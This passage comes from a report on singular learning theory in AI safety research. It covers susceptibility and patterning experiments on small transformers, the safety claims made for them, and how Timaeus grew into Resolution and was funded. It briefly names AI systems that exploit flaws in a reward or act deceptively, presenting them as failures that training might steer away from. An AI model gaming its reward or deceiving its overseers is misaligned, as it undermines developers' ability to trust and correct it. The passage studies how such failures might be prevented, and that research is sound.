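where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which replaces the ordinary inverse when a matrix has none.

In the two-weight example, suppose the aim is to lower the average for u by 0.004 and raise the average for v by the same amount. The formula gives a shift of five percentage points of the data from prose to code. Calculated exactly, this shift lowers the average for u by 0.0037 and raises the average for v by 0.0043. To first order, no mixture of code and prose lowers both averages, since more of one means less of the other. In general, some targets cannot be reached with the available data, and others require large changes to the data because the network responds only weakly in that direction.

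Wang and Murfet first tried to control the induction circuit in the small language model. The component that separates this circuit from the other heads also gives every token a score. Using this score, they multiplied the training loss on tokens in strong repeated pairs by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models with each multiplier.

Induction heads almost entirely failed to form with a weight of 0, and formed earlier and more strongly with weights of 2 and 4. Ordinary models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while models with a weight of 4 often had three. A weight of 0 also shifted the response to numbers and word endings, so the change extended beyond the circuit. The ordinary models had the lowest loss on ordinary text, so even strengthening the circuit made the model slightly worse overall.

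The result shows that the calculation can identify relevant tokens, but not that it was needed here. A model will predictably fail to learn repeated pairs if training ignores them, and a simple rule that finds repeated pairs might select much the same tokens with almost no computation. Computing the susceptibilities took about 7.7 billion forward passes, some 500 times the compute needed to train the model once.

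In the second experiment, a harder test, a small transformer has to decide whether a sequence of up to 40 parentheses is properly nested. The training data leave out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are not nested. Two rules therefore fit all the training examples, one that checks the nesting and one that only compares the two counts. Li and others had found in 2025 that models trained on such data learn one rule or the other, depending partly on the random starting point. The excluded sequences show which rule a model has learned, because only a model that compares counts accepts them.

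Because the two solutions have the same loss, their LLCs decide which one the posterior favours. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for training examples that would raise one LLC more than the other. They measured the susceptibilities of 30 trained models to 1,024 examples and compared the three models that most clearly checked nesting with the three that most clearly counted. Two kinds of examples stood out:

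- "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. They should raise the LLC of the nesting solution.
- "Almost equal" sequences have counts that differ by two, and closing parentheses are ahead for much of their length. They should raise the LLC of the counting solution.

They generated more sequences of each kind, used them to replace a large share of the incorrect sequences in the training data, and trained 100 models on each dataset. The table gives the average accuracy on the excluded sequences, where 1 means that every model checks nesting and 0 means that every model counts.

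| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" sequences | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" sequences | 0.497 |

Both datasets moved the models in the predicted direction, and with the "almost nested" sequences all 100 models learned to count. The two rules give the same answer on every added example, so Wang and Murfet changed how the models generalise without training them on any case where the rules disagree.

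The explanation is less well supported than the result. In measurements on 15 existing models, the "almost nested" data raised the LLC of the nesting solutions and left that of the counting solutions nearly unchanged, as predicted. But the "almost equal" data, which should have raised the LLC of the counting solutions, lowered the LLC everywhere, most of all for the nesting solutions. The difference in LLC between the two kinds of solution still moved in favour of nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data, which removed about two thirds of the original incorrect sequences, was too large for a linear approximation. The loose relation between susceptibilities and the LLC could also be responsible.

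The results may have a simpler explanation that does not involve the posterior. In an "almost nested" sequence, closing parentheses get ahead of opening ones only in the last two places, so checking the nesting offers little advantage over comparing the totals. In an "almost equal" sequence, the totals differ by only two, while the nesting fails in many places. Each dataset may therefore reward one rule more than the other during training. The patterning calculation assumes that SGD finds the solutions that the posterior favours. Wang and Murfet count their results as further evidence for that hypothesis, but the same shift would occur if the simpler explanation were correct.

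### Data from physical systems

Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) extended the method beyond language in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*. Experimenters can often adjust a quantity in a physical system, such as temperature, which provides a natural way to change the data.

Their first system is a 16 × 16 grid in which each site is occupied with probability h. They keep only grids in which a connected path of occupied sites runs from the bottom row to the top. A transformer with 15 million parameters, trained on grids with h between 0.35 and 0.6, learns to predict the sites one at a time. Some sites are critical, meaning they must be occupied for a path to exist, given the sites the model has already seen.

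Averaged over all sites, the susceptibility to h mainly reflected how well the model had adjusted to the range of h in its training data. The contribution from critical sites was larger at low h throughout training. Hitchcock and colleagues inferred that grids with low h are the best examples for learning about paths. They tested this by training new models on data weighted towards low or high h, then having each complete half-finished grids. The models that saw more low-h grids learned to produce connected paths sooner.

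This result was perhaps predictable, since a path through a sparsely occupied grid is more likely to depend on a single site. But it was less clear from simpler measurements. Neither the loss nor the size of its gradient ranked the values of h correctly. Comparing the gradients at critical sites with the overall gradients gave a consistent order, but the measure changed sign twice while the model was learning.

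The second system consists of 64 particles that fall and collide in a box, and a transformer with about 433,000 parameters predicts their next positions and velocities. This system has no natural quantity to adjust, so the researchers chose a function ψ of the state x, the total force of all collisions, and weighted each state in proportion to exp(hψ(x)). Raising h then produces data with more collisions. This method works for almost any data and any measurable property, and testing additional properties takes little extra computation once the sampler has run.

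Early in training, the attention heads had a positive susceptibility to collisions, which turned negative just as the error on colliding particles began to fall quickly. The susceptibility of the whole network stayed flat, so the change was visible only when the researchers looked at the attention heads, which pass information between particles. Unlike in the grid experiment, the researchers did not test their interpretation by changing the training data.

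Hitchcock and colleagues used the RMSProp version of the sampler and chose its settings based on signs of stable sampling, without looking at the susceptibilities. They did not systematically test how much the results depend on those settings.

### The size of the models and the question of safety

Researchers have taken these measurements on much larger models than they have interpreted. Baker and colleagues computed susceptibilities for all 384 attention heads of two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. A single set of trained weights cost about $2,000 to analyze for the smaller model and $5,000 for the larger. They report these runs as evidence that the computation is affordable, not as an account of what the models contain. They do not expect principal component analysis to be enough for models of this size, and leave open whether more elaborate methods will find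 more complex structures.

The structures that researchers have found using susceptibilities are in Pythia-14M, the two physical simulators and the language model with 3 million parameters. The retraining experiments used the small language model, the parentheses classifiers and the grid model, and the largest of these has 15 million parameters.

None of these results concerns a safety property of a deployed system. Wang and Murfet suggest that patterning could make unwanted solutions, such as policies that exploit flaws in a reward, more complex and therefore less likely to emerge from training. They call such applications "prospective" and write that the link between their measurements and safety needs further study. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues likewise consider it unclear whether the field's current approaches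 can deal with the crucial failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

The parentheses experiment also depended on having models that had already learned each rule, which Wang and Murfet could tell apart by testing them on the excluded sequences. To steer a model away from deception in the same way, a developer would need a deceptive model to measure and a reliable test to recognise it, which they may not have.

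## Organisations, money and spread, 2023 to 2026

Most of the experiments on trained networks came from a small group of researchers in Melbourne and at Timaeus, which Jesse Hoogland and others founded in October 2023. In 2026 Timaeus became part of a much larger organisation with a wider purpose.

### Timaeus

Hoogland became executive director, Stan van Wingerden managed operations and finances, and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel took charge of strategy and outreach. Daniel Murfet, who had set the research agenda, kept his post at the University of Melbourne. In its founding announcement, Timaeus said it would pursue breakthroughs in alignment "using deep ideas from mathematics and the sciences", starting with singular learning theory and developmental interpretability. It also planned to create safety evaluations based on an understanding of how a model works. Its funding was the Manifund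 grant, which it put at $142,000. Evan Hubinger, one of the main donors, became an adviser.

The founders thought AI safety had too few senior researchers to supervise newcomers, and they hoped the theory would attract established mathematicians and physicists. In the months after the Berkeley summit they organised a retreat in Amsterdam, a hackathon in Melbourne and a conference in Oxford. In August 2025 Timaeus and two other research organisations, PIBBSS and Simplex, held ODYSSEY, a five-day conference in Berkeley on theoretical alignment in general.

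The founders still thought the strongest criticism of their programme was that phase transitions might be rare. When a reader asked whether anyone had established such transitions outside toy models, one of the team replied that nobody had, though he was fairly confident they existed. He also described a way the programme could fail that the original proposal had not listed. There might be a few large, obvious transitions and many small ones that take enormous computation to detect, with a wide gap in size between them. If the transitions that matter for safety are among the small ones, the theory's tools may never detect them.

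The table gives the size and funding that the two organisations reported. Resolution is the larger organisation that Timaeus joined.

| Date | Organisation | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Timaeus | 4 | $142,000 |
| February 2025 | Timaeus | 8, soon up to 12 | about $2.5 million for 2025 |
| Spring 2026 | Timaeus | about 20 | no figure given |
| Summer 2026 | Resolution | nearly 30 | $108 million, plus $52 million with conditions |

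In a review of its work in 2024, Timaeus claimed three main research successes: verifying basic predictions of the theory in neural networks, scaling its measurements to models with billions of parameters, and developing a clearer view of how the theory could contribute to AI safety. The first claim somewhat overstates the evidence, because the local learning coefficient (LLC) fell during some stages of transformer training, which the theory's phase transitions do not allow.

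The second claim is more about how many samples are needed than about accuracy. Timaeus had feared that larger models would need far more samples, but found that a few hundred from a handful of chains often gave consistent values. Consistency is a weak check on accuracy, because chains with the same bias agree with one another.

Timaeus also described two projects with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. In the first, researchers would use the theory to tell whether a model had passed a test by memorising answers or by learning something general. The second concerned the theft of a model's weights. Compressing the weights leaves a thief less data to smuggle out, so knowing the theoretical limit on compression would help defenders. Later in 2025, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues published compression experiments on Pythia models that bear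 on this question.

In its plans for 2025, Timaeus expected to apply its methods to models with tens of billions of parameters and to show concrete safety improvements in the most advanced models available within six to twelve months. The susceptibility measurements published that year covered models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and in 2026 Wang and Murfet still called safety applications "prospective".

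Much of the money for this growth came from Open Philanthropy, which recommended two grants to Timaeus totalling $1,557,000. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* dates them to January 2025. If Timaeus spent all the money in 2025, the grants covered about three fifths of that year's budget. Open Philanthropy's stated reason was that a better understanding of how data and architecture determine generalisation "could lead to valuable applications in AI alignment".

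By spring 2026, Timaeus had offices in Berkeley, Melbourne and London. Its funders included AISI and Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its two main research programmes were based on susceptibilities and patterning. Applicants did not need to know singular learning theory in depth, but Timaeus wanted people who could supervise AI research assistants, which already did calculations, ran experiments and wrote code for the team. Checking that work had become the main bottleneck.

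### Resolution

In June 2026 Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi of Timaeus joined Geoffrey Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau of AISI to found Sequent, a non-profit. Irving was AISI's chief scientist and had earlier worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, where he helped develop the method of training language models on human preferences. By then Murfet had given up his tenured post to work at Timaeus. The founders wanted 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

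About two weeks later they discovered that a friend and former colleague had just launched a formal verification company with the same name, and they renamed their organisation Resolution. Resolution explained that the new name refers both to a method of generating proofs in logic and to the resolution of singularities, the geometric technique at the centre of Watanabe's proof.

In the launch post, Resolution said it aimed to find principled reasons to expect that a system which behaves well in training and testing will also behave well in situations that nobody can control. The founders did not think any single approach was highly likely to provide such reasons, so they planned to pursue several. They listed five research areas: learning theory, scalable oversight, heuristic arguments, game theory, and the study of the "personas" that language models adopt. Singular learning theory is one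 of three topics under learning theory.

Scalable oversight means using AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems that are too capable for people to check alone. In one version, called debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. Theorists can sometimes prove that honest argument is the best strategy in debate, but the proof is of little use if training never leads the systems to that strategy. The founders hope learning theory can predict whether it will.

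They wrote that the theory might supply "the knobs", meaning the points in training where an intervention most influences a model's behaviour, but "not the settings", meaning what that behaviour should be. They look to scalable oversight for the settings. Even the claim about the knobs is a hope, and the best evidence for it is the parentheses experiment, in which Wang and Murfet changed which of two rules a small transformer learned.

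Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving in July. Of this, $108 million is firm, and $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the organisation needs. The money will pay for researchers, AI models that do part of the research, and small and medium-sized experiments, but not for training large models. A small part of the $108 million is for grants to others. Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (Pirate Wires, 2026).

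The firm part of the grant alone is about 43 times Timaeus's 2025 budget, but not all of it should be counted as funding for singular learning theory. Resolution did not announce how it would divide the money among research areas or how many years it should last. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now, and it had supported Timaeus since at least January 2025. The grant therefore shows that an existing supporter had grown more confident, but it is little evidence of whether the theory had won over new funders. The decision took six weeks from the first conversation.

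By August, Resolution had merged with Timaeus, according to a recruiting notice in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. It soon added a team to study agent foundations, the attempt to build a general theory of minds that reason and act, as Gillen describes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*. One member is Scott Garrabrant, whose work Murfet had thought far from statistical learning theory when Gietelink Oldenziel first wrote to him. None of the projects Gillen lists uses Watanabe's theory, and he writes that joining should not be read as endorsing everything else at Resolution.

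The merger may change how newcomers enter the field. Hoogland learned the theory in a mentoring programme and Carroll as a master's student. For now, Resolution plans to hire experienced researchers rather than people who still need substantial mentoring. Its founders acknowledge that this could harm younger researchers and are discussing the problem with other organisations. Gillen's team intends to take on interns and junior researchers later.

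### Use of the theory outside this circle

Nobody appears to have published a count of the papers that use singular learning theory, so individual examples are the best available evidence of its spread. The 2023 announcement lists the team, the advisers and nine collaborators, which allows a rough check of who is independent of the group. It does not list Kurumadani, Graziani, or Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues, who calculate or bound λ, nor does it list Cullen or Lakkapragada, who tested the theory on grokking. Any of these researchers may have formed ties with the group later.

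Interest is clearest in algebraic geometry. Geometers call λ the real log canonical threshold and have long studied its complex counterpart. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues say the literature on the real version is sparse by comparison. *Real log canonical thresholds and real log canonical thresholds with signs* (2026) studies the real version for its own sake and gives examples where it lacks properties of the complex version.

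A small model shows one such difference. Suppose a model with three weights predicts the number x² + y² + z², and the true value is 0. The excess loss is proportional to (x² + y² + z²)², which is below ε in a ball with a radius of order ε^(1/4) and a volume of order ε^(3/4), so λ = 3/4. If the true value is instead a tiny positive number, the best parameters form a sphere and λ drops to 1/2. Over the complex numbers, the threshold is 1/2 in both cases, because the sum of three squares is zero on a whole surface and not just at one point. A small change like this can never lower the complex threshold, so statisticians can't simply borrow the geometers' complex results.

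Some papers mention the theory without using it. *On the Divisorial Geometry of Volume Asymptotics of Sublevel Sets* (2026) refers to singular learning theory only as context and deals entirely with the complex threshold. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) uses Watanabe's work more directly, taking a local version of λ as a basic concept for studying learning models.

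The evidence of independent uptake is weaker in physics and in applied safety work, where the theory has reached new subjects through people with ties to its existing researchers. The experiments on grids and colliding particles extended the methods to physical data, but Hitchcock had already published with Hoogland. Liam Carroll now develops safety assurance tools based on the theory at the Gradient Institute, but Timaeus jointly funded his position and Murfet had supervised his thesis.

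The interpretability survey by Barez and colleagues is a better sign of wider recognition. None of its 27 authors lists Timaeus or Resolution as an affiliation. They list developmental interpretability as one of six main research orientations in the field, and they discuss singular learning theory as one of two theoretical approaches to sudden changes in training. The other is saddle-to-saddle dynamics, in which gradient descent slows down near a series of flat points in the loss and learns a more complex solution after each one.

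In their survey, Barez and colleagues treat the match between LLC curves and known stages of transformer training as the programme's central empirical result, but they note that the evidence is largely retrospective. Researchers have measured the LLC in saved copies of a network after training and matched its changes to events they already knew about. No one has used it to predict a transition before it happened. Barez and colleagues make the same criticism of nearly all early-warning signals based on a network's internals. The lack of predictions is a serious gap for a programme that hoped to warn developers about dangerous capabilities as they formed.

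They describe developmental interpretability as mainly a search for explanations, and assign forecasting and intervention to a separate orientation. This description fits most of the published results, but not the patterning experiments, which intervene in training.

There appears to be no public record of an AI company using the theory to train or test a model. The closest thing is attention from individuals such as Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who welcomed the launch of Sequent in his newsletter. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, wrote that such organisations improve the chances of finding better alignment techniques. He listed learning theory among Sequent's research areas but did not mention singular learning theory. The founders of Resolution themselves wrote in June 2026 that no non-profit working on alignment theory had yet affected how deep learning works at frontier scale.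 Companies could be using the theory privately, but Murfet and Hoogland would have had good reason to mention a public example.

Watanabe has continued his research separately from these organisations. He reached the retirement age of 65 in March 2024 and became professor emeritus at the Tokyo Institute of Technology the following month. Since May 2024 he has been a visiting senior researcher at RIKEN's Center for Advanced Intelligence Project. RIKEN is the Japanese research institute where Amari also worked. Watanabe's work had won recognition in Japan long before the revival, including the Ichimura Prize for Science in 2006.
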